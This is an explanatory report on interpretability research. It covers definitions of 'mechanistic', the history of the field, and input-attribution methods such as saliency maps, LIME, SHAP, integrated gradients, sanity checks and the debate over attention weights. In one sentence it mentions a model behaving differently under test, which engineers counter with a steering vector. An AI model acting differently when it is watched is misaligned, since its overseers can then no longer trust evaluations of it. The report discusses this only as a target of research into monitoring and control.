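# Non-mechanistic interpretability research on real models and tasks, and its relation to the mechanistic school

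## What counts as non-mechanistic interpretability

Interpretability is the part of machine learning research that tries to understand what a trained neural network does and why. It is needed because engineers don't choose the millions or billions of numbers inside a network by hand, but write a training procedure that adjusts them. A network can therefore sort photographs or translate text well even when its makers can't explain how.

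Since 2020, one research community has tried to recover the algorithms inside neural networks by analyzing their components, an approach its members call mechanistic interpretability. "Non-mechanistic" is a rough label for a larger and older body of work from computer vision, language processing and general machine learning, which continues today and mostly concerns full-size networks on practical tasks. Researchers use "mechanistic" in at least four ways, and some very common techniques count as mechanistic under some definitions but not others.

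### Networks and their parts

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. An image enters as pixel values, and text enters as numbers that stand for its words. The first layer multiplies these numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule, such as replacing every negative sum with zero. The next layer does the same to the results. A basic layer computes h = max(0, Wx + b), where x is the layer's input, W the table of weights, b a list of constants and h the list of results. Each number in h is the activation of one neuron, and the whole list is also called the layer's hidden state. Training sets W and b, while h changes with every input. The last layer produces the output, for example a probability for each possible next word.

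*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of reading such weights in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One neuron in its later layers responds to cars because its weights favour window detectors in the upper part of the neuron's field of view and wheel detectors in the lower part. The paper calls a set of features like these, together with the weights that connect them, a circuit. A feature, in this usage, is a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted sum of neurons, and is often just a single neuron. Later writers use "circuit" more loosely, for any group of internal components that together carry out a particular behaviour.

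Many neurons respond to more than one kind of thing. Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and saw them as a major obstacle, since a connection between two neurons with five meanings each is in effect 25 connections. A popular solution is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to approximate the first network's activations as a sum, h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where the d's are directions from a large learned set and nearly all the f's are zero for any given input. Researchers then look at the inputs on which a particular f is large and try to name its direction.

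Current language models are transformers, which also contain attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. For each position, a head computes weights that determine how much information it takes from every other available position. The standard example of a mechanism built from heads is "induction heads", which Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described in 2022. Suppose a model has to predict the letter after "ABABA". According to the summary in *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), some heads search for an earlier A, others attend to whatever followed it, and the model predicts B.

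The kind of network and the kind of task also matter. A real model is one trained to perform well rather than to be studied, and a real task is one for which people use networks because no short program solves it. InceptionV1 classifying photographs meets both definitions. A small network that researchers train to study modular arithmetic meets neither, since one line of code can do the arithmetic. Much work falls in between. Wang and colleagues (2023) traced how GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes a sentence with the right one of two names. The model is real, though tiny by current standards, but the rule "pick the name that has appeared only once" solves the task on the sentence templates they used.

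The boundary between toy and real models moves as models grow. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, grouped GPT-2 Small with toy models, as too far from current systems for findings to carry over safely. This boundary also doesn't separate mechanistic from non-mechanistic research, since the mechanistic school began with InceptionV1, a real model on a real task.

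### How the word came into use

An early use of the word "mechanistic" is in the contributor notes to *Zoom In*, published on 10 March 2020, which record that Chris Olah began trying in 2018 to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". Saphra and Wiegreffe date the first public use of the full term "mechanistic interpretability" to the Circuits thread, the series of articles that *Zoom In* opened and that ran until April 2021. They credit Olah with coining the term and report that he has confirmed more than once that he meant it to exclude saliency methods.

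A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by how strongly it influenced the network's output. In 2020 saliency maps were the dominant kind of interpretability in computer vision, but researchers already distrusted them, partly because some maps barely depended on the network's learned weights. Computer vision also dominated machine learning at the time. Saphra counted papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, and found that over three times as many cited the main vision conference as cited any conference in computational linguistics. Circuit analysis differed sharply from saliency mapping because it tried to describe what the network did with the evidence in an image, not just where that evidence was.

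Olah and colleagues drew a second contrast, in the size of the claims. They wrote that most interpretability work seeks simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour, and that it is very hard to say anything robustly true at that scale. They proposed making small claims that an experiment could refute. Anyone who understands a circuit, for example, should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. They went further with the neurons that detect curves, setting all the weights by hand according to their account of the algorithm, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the originals. They acknowledged that a statement about a circuit covers far less than a statement about the model. In 2020 they could only hope that statements about models would eventually break down into statements about circuits.

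The first explicit definition came in 2021, after several of these researchers had moved to Anthropic and switched from images to language. Elhage and colleagues, as quoted by Saphra and Wiegreffe, compared their work to that of a programmer who tries to "reverse engineer complicated binaries into human-readable source code". Programmers write source code, which has names and a visible structure. A compiler turns it into a binary, a file of instructions that a machine runs easily but a person can hardly read. Reverse engineering means recovering something like the source code from the binary. In 2022, Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* matched the network's parameters to the binary and its architecture to the machine that runs it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) stated the strongest version of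 the goal, a complete specification of the network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode.

The analogy is imperfect because binaries are compiled from source code, but nobody wrote source code for a neural network, so there may be nothing comparably readable to recover. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) address this problem. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and they tie the field's prospects to a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They require a mechanistic explanation to be about the model itself, refer to things that really exist in it, describe causes and be falsifiable. Much of the work now called mechanistic would have difficulty meeting all four requirements.

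### Four senses of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe, who both come from language processing, sorted the actual uses of the word into two technical senses and two cultural ones.

In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic interpretability is research that discovers causal mechanisms inside a network. A causal mechanism is a function that determines some variables from others in a lawlike way, and here the variables must include the network's intermediate representations. This definition excludes tests that compare only inputs and outputs, and studies that describe what the activations correlate with but never intervene on them. Some researchers use a narrower definition that requires the complete causal path from input to output. The induction heads account would not meet it, because it leaves out how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern and how attention to an earlier B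 turns into a prediction of B.

The broad technical sense covers any research that describes a model's internals, causal or not. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the shift towards this sense may have been inevitable, since nobody can reverse-engineer a network without first looking inside. They cite a definition from the organisers of a 2024 ICML workshop, which still refers to reverse-engineering algorithms but mentions examining weights and activations without specifying which methods count.

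In the narrow cultural sense, mechanistic work is whatever the mechanistic community produces. The two authors applied this definition by looking at how a paper's lead authors entered the field. They counted those who came through the mechanistic community or the associated AI alignment community as mechanistic, and those with close ties to the computational linguistics conferences as non-mechanistic. The broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research, especially on language models, because researchers from the older tradition have increasingly adopted the fashionable name. Under this broad definition, no interpretability research is non-mechanistic.

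### Two later attempts to draw the line

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) returned to something close to the narrow technical sense, with two criteria. The analysis must examine model internals, meaning intermediate representations, individual components or learned parameters. It must also support causal claims through interventions such as deleting a component or replacing its activations.

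These criteria are clear, but the survey does not apply them throughout. It later defines mechanistic interpretability as examining internal computations in relation to behaviour, without mentioning intervention. It also lists sparse autoencoders among the mechanistic methods, while noting that many of the features they extract may be non-causal or illusory. Extracting features without intervening on them would seem to meet only the first criterion. A survey has reason to take a broad scope, and the authors say they cover descriptive methods in depth because these often supply the targets for later interventions.

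Google DeepMind cut the field differently. "Mechanistic", for the team, means about internals, and "interpretability" means about understanding or explaining behaviour. Crossing the two gives four cells:

| | Aim: understand or explain behaviour | Aim: anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Uses weights or activations | Mechanistic interpretability | "Model internals" |
| Does not use them | Black-box interpretability | Standard machine learning |

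The table takes account of a method's purpose but not of whether it is causal. For example, engineers might subtract a direction from a model's activations (a steering vector) to stop the model from behaving differently under test. This is a causal intervention on internals, but the team files it under "model internals" because the aim is control rather than understanding. The definition is deliberately broad, because the team observes that many people in the community already work on things that reverse-engineering does not describe. Its example is the sparse autoencoder, which in its view leaves too large an approximation error to count as reverse-engineering and concerns representations rather than mechanisms. A broad definition also suited the team's plans, since it had by then turned away from complete reverse-engineering as its own goal.

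### Four techniques under each scheme

Four techniques illustrate the disagreements. The first is a gradient saliency map, which shows the derivative of the network's score for, say, "dog" with respect to each pixel. The second is a linear probe, for which a researcher collects activations from one layer for many sentences, labels each sentence (past tense or not, for example) and trains a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations alone. If the classifier succeeds, the layer contains that information in an easily readable form. The third is activation patching, in which the researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies an activation from the first run into the second and checks whether the output changes. The fourth is reading the step-by-step reasoning that many current language models write before they answer.

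The table applies each scheme to these cases. Some entries are inferences from the definitions, since the sources do not discuss every pairing.

| Technique | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural | Barez and colleagues | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | No | No | Depends on who does it | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Linear probe | No | Yes | Depends on who does it | Yes | Only with a follow-up intervention | Yes, if the aim is to explain |
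| Activation patching | Yes | Yes | Depends on who does it | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the aim is to explain |
| Reading written reasoning | No | No | Depends on who does it | Yes | No | No: black-box interpretability |

Activation patching is the easiest case to classify. It counts as mechanistic under every technical scheme, and is hard to place only under the narrow cultural sense of the term. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues first applied the technique to neural networks in 2020, outside the mechanistic community. In his popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda nevertheless classified activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to the ROME paper, which he classified as non-mechanistic.

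Research on a model's written reasoning is nearly as easy to classify, and it falls at the non-mechanistic end. The reasoning is text the model outputs, so studying it doesn't involve the model's internals. Researchers can get causal evidence by editing the reasoning and rerunning the model, but they are still intervening on text.

The choice of scheme matters most in practice for linear probes, because so many people use them. A probe alone shows that information is available in a layer, but not whether the rest of the network uses it. It therefore counts as mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow one. Barez and colleagues consider it mechanistic once someone intervenes along the direction it found. Google DeepMind classifies the same trained probe by its use, as mechanistic interpretability when it helps to explain a behaviour and as "model internals" when it monitors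 for misuse.

Definitions of mechanistic interpretability disagree about saliency maps. Barez and colleagues exclude them because the scores describe pixels rather than the computation between input and output. Google DeepMind does not classify them, but its definition, read literally, includes them, because computing the gradient requires the network's weights and the purpose is to explain an output. Saliency maps would then count as mechanistic, even though the word "mechanistic" was coined specifically to exclude them. Including them is less strange now that the mechanistic community has adopted gradient-based attribution, as Saphra and Wiegreffe note.

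This report uses "mechanistic school" in the narrow cultural sense, to mean the community that grew out of the Circuits articles. "Non-mechanistic" covers interpretability research from the older tradition outside that community, whatever the technique. A technical definition would classify part of the older tradition as mechanistic, starting with the activation patching of 2020, and would obscure the fact that two groups arrived at similar methods separately. The cultural definition depends only on who did the work, so it doesn't indicate how good the evidence is. The evidence has to be judged separately for each finding, and the two criteria of Barez and colleagues are a reasonable place to start.

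### Timeline

Researchers were studying the insides of neural networks before any of these labels existed. Barez and colleagues trace this work back to studies such as Elman's in 1991, which followed the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it read a sentence word by word. The dates below come mostly from Barez and colleagues' history and from the slides Saphra and Wiegreffe used to present their paper.

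- 2012–2014: AlexNet showed in 2012 that deep networks could recognise objects in photographs. By 2014 Zeiler and Fergus had visualised what its filters respond to, and Simonyan and colleagues had published saliency maps for image classifiers.
- 2015–2017: Language researchers began to train probes on hidden states. LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), two general tools for scoring the parts of an input, appeared.
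- November 2018: Language researchers held the first BlackBoxNLP workshop on interpretability.
- 2019: Jain and Wallace, and Wiegreffe and Pinter, argued over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions.
- March 2020: *Zoom In* opened the Circuits thread. In July the main computational linguistics conference added a track for interpretability.
- December 2021: Olah and his colleagues, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models with a new series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Their report on induction heads followed in March 2022.
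- 2023: The first papers to label themselves mechanistic appeared at ICLR, an academic machine learning conference.
- 2024: Researchers scaled sparse autoencoders to models with billions of parameters, and ICML hosted its first workshop on mechanistic interpretability.
- December 2025: Google DeepMind's team announced its turn from complete reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability.
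- 2026: Barez and colleagues published their survey with the two criteria.

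## Showing which parts of an input matter

Input attribution scores each part of an input, such as a pixel, a word or an entry in a medical record, by how much it influenced the output. The best-known methods appeared between 2013 and 2017. All of them work on full-size networks, and some need no access to the network's internals. By the time Olah chose a new name to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, tests had shown that popular attribution methods could produce convincing results that depended very little on the model they were supposed to explain. Mechanistic researchers later used attribution too, but to score a model's internal components instead of parts of its input.

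The simplest way to measure how much part of an input matters is to remove it and see how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), did this by covering patches of a photograph and recording the classifier's output for each. This requires a separate run of the network for every patch, and removing one part at a time can miss effects that depend on two parts together. Most later methods were meant to fix one of these problems.

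### Gradient saliency

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a case where the answer is obvious. Suppose the score for a class is a weighted sum of pixels, S(I) = w·I + b, where I is the image written out as a list of numbers. The size of each weight then shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network doesn't compute a weighted sum, but very close to a particular image I₀ a weighted sum approximates it:

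S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

Each entry of w is a derivative that measures how fast the score changes as one pixel value changes. For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute derivative among each pixel's colour channels and drew these values as a map. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, produces the whole map in a single pass.

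They tested the maps in a 2013 contest for locating objects in photographs. Their network had learned from 1.2 million images with class labels but no object positions. They took the most salient pixels, used colour to extend them to the rest of the object, and drew a box around the result. The error rate was 46.4%, counting an image as correct if any of five guesses was right. The winner had an error rate of 29.9% and the team's own entry from the year before had 50.0%, and both had trained on positions. So the derivatives contain information about where an object is. It is harder to say whether they show why the network chose a label, because a network can recognise an object partly from its background, and a map that located the object perfectly would then be misleading.

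### LIME and the husky experiment

A derivative describes tiny changes to single pixels, which are not what people have in mind when they ask for a reason. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method that works with larger pieces and treats the model as a black box. They called it LIME, for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It explains one prediction at a time:

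1. Divide the input x into pieces that a person can recognise, such as words, or patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many variants z of the input by deleting random pieces. In an image, deleting a patch means painting it grey.
3. Run the model f on every variant.
4. Fit a linear model g to the outputs, with one weight per piece, and count variants close to the original more heavily.
5. Keep only a few pieces, for example ten, so that a person can read the result.

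In symbols, the fit minimises Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))², where z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which pieces are present. The proximity weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. The method's generality makes it slow. Explaining one prediction of Inception, an image classifier from Google, took Ribeiro and colleagues about ten minutes on their set-up. They also pointed out that the choice of pieces limits what an explanation can express. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", for example, no set of patches will show that the sepia tone is the reason.

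A classifier trained to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. A version trained with many such words manually removed did worse on the original test (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%).

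In the better-known experiment with huskies and wolves, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately gave a simple classifier a flaw. They trained it on 20 photographs, using features from an early layer of Inception, and chose the photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. The classifier had misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow, and got the other eight right. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, both before and after seeing LIME's explanations of the same images. The number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25.

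This is decent evidence that an attribution map can point people to a crude shortcut. It is weaker evidence about LIME in particular, because the study had no control group. Twelve students had spotted the snow without an explanation, and some of the others might have noticed it on a second look. An engineer who suspected the background could also test the classifier on more huskies in snow. The newsgroup case is a better argument for the method, because nobody had planted that flaw, and according to Ribeiro and colleagues many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers for the same task that would not generalise.

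### Shapley values and SHAP

Deleting pieces of an input raises the problem of how to divide the credit among pieces that work together. The Shapley value is game theory's standard way to divide a team's earnings among its members. Each member's share is the change in earnings when that member joins, averaged over all possible orders in which the members could join one by one.

Take a model that scores the sentiment of a two-word phrase:

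| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "not" | −1 |
| "bad" | −2 |
| "not bad" | +1 |

If "not" is added first, it changes the score from 0 to −1, a contribution of −1. Then "bad" changes it from −1 to +1, a contribution of +2. If "bad" is added first, it contributes −2, and "not" then contributes +3. The averages are (−1 + 3)/2 = +1 for "not" and (2 − 2)/2 = 0 for "bad". These add up to +1, the model's score for the full phrase.

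The general formula for part i of an input with M parts is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of parts that leave out i, v(S) is the model's score when only the parts in S are present, and the factorials give the share of orderings in which exactly the parts in S come before i. With two words, both weights are 1/2.

Adding "bad" changes the score by two points in either order, once upwards and once downwards, so its Shapley value is 0. That value is correct, but a reader would probably conclude that the model ignores the word. A different model that gives +1 whenever "not" is present, and does ignore "bad", would also have Shapley values of +1 for "not" and 0 for "bad". The two explanations are identical, although only the first model has learned that "not" reverses "bad". The meaning of the phrase depends on this interaction, which a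 list with one number per word cannot show.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought these values into mainstream machine learning under the name SHAP. They showed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of one form, a constant plus one number for each part that is present. They then required three properties:

- The numbers must add up to the model's actual output (local accuracy).
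- Absent parts must receive zero (missingness).
- If the model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its number must not fall (consistency).

Only Shapley values satisfy all three properties within this form. This is a strong theorem about how to choose the numbers, but it doesn't guarantee that one number per part is enough, and for "not bad" it isn't.

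The sentiment example also shows that LIME's linear fit may not match the model on the complete input. A fit that counts all four rows of the table equally also gives weights of +1 and 0, but its constant is −1, so it predicts 0 for "not bad" where the model gives +1. Lundberg and Lee derived a way of weighting the rows in LIME's regression that makes it return exactly the Shapley values. The empty and complete inputs get infinite weight, which forces the fit to match the model exactly on both. This version, called Kernel SHAP, needs far fewer runs of the model than working through every combination of words, of which a 20-word sentence has over a million.

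Most models cannot run on an input with parts missing, so the meaning of "absent" has to be defined. SHAP defines v(S) as the model's average output given the parts that are present, but in practice people usually fill in the missing parts with values drawn as if the parts were independent, which they rarely are. In a medical record, this can produce combinations of values that no patient could have, and the model's outputs for those combinations are then used in the explanation for a real patient.

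### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) went back to gradients and fixed a defect in gradient saliency, which can give no credit to an input that affects the output. Its example is a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

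Their remedy is to pick a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and to average the derivatives along the straight line from the baseline to the real input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average derivative is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the change in output. The attributions always add up to the change in output, F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Approximating the attributions takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations, which is practical for large networks.

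"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" argues from axioms because it found no experiment that could separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of altering the data. A common experiment alters the pixels with the highest scores and checks whether the output drops. But an altered image may look like nothing in the training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone.

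The axioms still leave a choice of method and baseline. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the 1, because the first number alone determines the output along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each number half the credit, because the output stays at 0 until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues called the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". The baseline also affects the result. With a black baseline, the formula multiplies the score of every black pixel by zero, so an animal's black stripes get no credit even if the network uses them to recognise it.

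### Tests that damaged confidence

Nobody knows the correct saliency map for a real network, so it is hard to prove a map right, but some errors are easier to detect. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a map depends on what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output layer down, and redrew the maps after each step. The networks included Inception v3, a full-size classifier of photographs, and small classifiers of clothing images and handwritten digits.

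The plain gradient changed, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative values while computing the gradient and produces very crisp pictures, did not change however much of the network was randomized. Neither did its combination with Grad-CAM. With integrated gradients, the rank correlation with the original map, taking positive and negative signs into account, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the maps for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird after several blocks had been randomized, so a person checking them by eye would have missed the failure. The bird remained visible because the formula multiplies the averaged gradient by the image (minus the baseline), and the image contains the bird.

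In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training data. The networks memorised the shuffled labels with over 95% accuracy but did no better than chance on new images. Maps from guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits. They also ran an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without using a network, and its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps. Many people had presumably judged maps by how well they outlined the object, which an edge detector also does.

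Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, had made the reverse check, looking for maps that changed when the model's behaviour did not. A neuron in the first layer computes w·x + b before its nonlinearity. Adding a constant m to every input and replacing the bias b with b − w·m leaves this value unchanged, since w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b. The original and modified networks therefore have identical weights and give the same prediction for an image and its shifted copy. The experiment used a three-layer network for handwritten digits, with pixels running from 0 to 1 for one version of the network and from −1 to 0 for the other, and both versions scored 98.3%.

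The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave the same maps for both copies. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave different maps, because the product includes the constant m. Integrated gradients gave different maps with an all-zeros baseline, but identical maps with a baseline filled with the darkest pixel value. Kindermans and colleagues then replaced the uniform constant with a checkerboard pattern, which appeared in the integrated gradients map under every baseline they tried. They also designed a shift meant to put a hand-drawn cat into the map of a digit.

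| Method | Weights randomised (map should change) | Inputs shifted, predictions unchanged (map should stay the same) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Stays the same |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Stays the same |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Not tested |
| Gradient × input | Looks similar, though signs are scrambled | Changes |
| Integrated gradients | Looks similar, though signs are scrambled | Depends on the baseline |

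The failure of guided backpropagation under random weights is more serious than the shift experiment's result for integrated gradients. A method that gives the same picture for a trained network and a random one is no use for debugging, and changing its settings wouldn't fix that. The shift experiment used a small network, and its result for integrated gradients can be explained by the choice of baseline. Zero means black when pixels run from 0 to 1 and white when they run from −1 to 0, so an all-zeros baseline compares the digit with a black image in one case and a white image in the other. If the experimenter also adds the shift m to the baseline, the formula gives identical maps. Users therefore need to justify their baseline, which is manageable for photographs but much harder for text or sound.

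*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images. When an image contains only one object, even a random network may produce a map that traces it. The 2021 experiments used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed the test. The original result is therefore partly due to the test images, and it doesn't show that guided backpropagation is always useless. It does show that a clear outline of the only object in an image isn't evidence that the map reflects what the network learned.

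Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to HiT, an image classifier designed to be interpretable, and found that randomising the weights changed the maps a great deal. The paper took this as a sign that the maps highlight the regions the model actually uses. That conclusion is too strong, because a map that depends on the weights in some meaningless way would also pass. The test can rule out a method, but passing it is only weak evidence that the method works.

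### Attention weights as explanations

Language researchers seemed to have a better source of attributions, because their networks appeared to produce them as part of making a prediction. Before transformers became standard, a typical text classifier was a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and computes a hidden state hₜ at each position t. An attention layer then gives each position a weight αₜ, with the weights summing to 1, and bases the prediction on the weighted sum Σ αₜhₜ. Researchers often printed the text with the highly weighted words shaded and presented those words as the reasons for the prediction.

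*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, using ten datasets that ranged from film reviews to hospital discharge summaries. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if they do, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

To measure agreement, they compared the ranking of words by attention with the ranking by gradient, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For their main recurrent network, a bidirectional LSTM, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 depending on the dataset and class. Attention agreed about as poorly with leave-one-out, which deletes each word in turn, although gradients and leave-one-out agreed noticeably better with each other. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple model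 that processes each word separately, the agreement between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. This suggests that the low agreement comes from how a recurrent network mixes information between words. Its hidden state at "waste" also contains information about the surrounding words, so a large weight at that position is not necessarily a large weight on the word.

In the other test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the trained network fixed. In a negative film review, the network attended mostly to "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. They found weights that focused on "was" instead and produced the same 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output for this review by a median of only 0.006. They very often found different weights that gave nearly the same output, and concluded that a text shaded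 by attention weight shouldn't be presented as the reason for a prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but criticized the experiment with alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, so it would never use weights inserted from outside. Jain and Wallace had also searched for alternative weights separately for each text. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the search could adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only one output. It would be surprising if such a search failed. Finally, an explanation need not be the only possible one, and people who use attention this way usually don't claim that theirs is.

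They then ran their own tests on the two-class tasks, first checking whether attention was needed by training networks with the weights fixed to be equal everywhere. On two news datasets the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell only slightly, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped both datasets, since attention can't explain much in a model that does about as well without it. Next they trained eight copies of the same network from different random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. It varied little on short film-review sentences. On the diabetes data, it varied so much for one class that the alternative weights of Jain and Wallace looked much less remarkable.

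Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained a complete rival network for each dataset, rewarding it for matching the original predictions while attending to different words. Such rivals existed, but their attention was less extreme than the weights Jain and Wallace had found text by text. To compare the two sets of weights, they gave each to a simple model that looks at words one at a time, and measured how well that model could then do the task:

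| Attention weights given to the word-by-word model | Diabetes | Anemia | Film sentences (SST) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the rival network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original network's weights helped everywhere, so they are not arbitrary. The rival's weights were worse than equal weights on both film datasets, but on the anemia data they were as good as the original ones, an exception to the paper's general statement that rival attention does badly in this test. The table shows that attention picks out words that are useful for the task, which a second model can confirm. It doesn't show whether the original network used those words in the way the weights suggest, which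 was the question Jain and Wallace had raised.

Later work narrowed the dispute but did not end it. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objected that the rival network has to copy the original's mistakes, which pushes it towards the same patterns in the data. It also argued that without a list of acceptable explanations, we cannot tell whether very different attention is a trick or a second legitimate reason. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same training method on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but could not get it to produce different attention. Alternatives may therefore be easy to find only in classification tasks that output a single number.

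Both sides came to agree that attention in recurrent networks is a poor stand-in for gradients or deletion, and that nobody should assume a shaded text is faithful without testing the particular model and dataset. They did not agree on whether attention can count as an explanation, because that depends on whether an explanation has to be unique. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) cautiously concluded that attention can help diagnose a model that attends to the wrong part of the input, provided one knows which part is right. The evidence in the original exchange came from networks with a single attention layer. Transformers have many layers, each with several heads, and researchers could also remove heads from them and see how the model's behavior changed.

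### Attribution applied to internal components

Mechanistic researchers still use attention maps. Saphra and Wiegreffe point to several mechanistic papers from 2023 that present attention patterns as saliency maps over the input, though they add that such papers more often confirm the pattern with an intervention. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) illustrates why that check matters. It measured attention in a language model under instructions not to use a particular word. In the conditions where most failures occurred, the share of attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model broke the rule and 0.012 when it obeyed. The share on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These figures are averages over heads, which could hide a difference in one or two heads. Still, average attention would not have helped predict violations, and the paper treats attention as a sign of where information is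 routed, which doesn't establish that the model uses it.

Gradients returned as well, for reasons of cost. Activation patching gives good causal evidence, but it needs a new run for every component, and a large model has a great many. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If a component has activation h in the current run and h* in the run that patching would copy from, and L is the output of interest, then

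effect of patching ≈ (h* − h) · ∂L/∂h

One backward pass supplies the derivative for every component. The estimate relies on the approximation that Simonyan and colleagues used in 2013, with an activation in place of the image, and it has the same weakness. Suppose an internal activation feeds into the flat function from the integrated gradients example, and is 2 in the current run and 0 in the other. Real patching would lower the output by 1, but the estimate is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0, so an important component looks irrelevant. Patching in the opposite direction has a true effect of 1, but the estimate is 2. Averaging the derivative at several points between h and h*, which amounts to applying integrated gradients inside the network, reduces the error. Researchers can sensibly use the estimate to screen thousands of components quickly and then patch the promising ones for real, although the screening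 can wrongly discard a component without anyone noticing.

Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, extend attribution to chains of influence inside a model. Researchers first train a replacement for some of the network's layers, built from sparse features that a person can try to name, much like those of a sparse autoencoder. For a given prompt, they hold the attention weights fixed at the values the original model computed. The influence of one feature on a later one is then the product of an activation and a weight, and the influences on each feature add up. The resulting diagram leads from the input words through intermediate features to the predicted word, with extra terms for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce. Barez and colleagues cite this work among recent discoveries of circuits in large language models.

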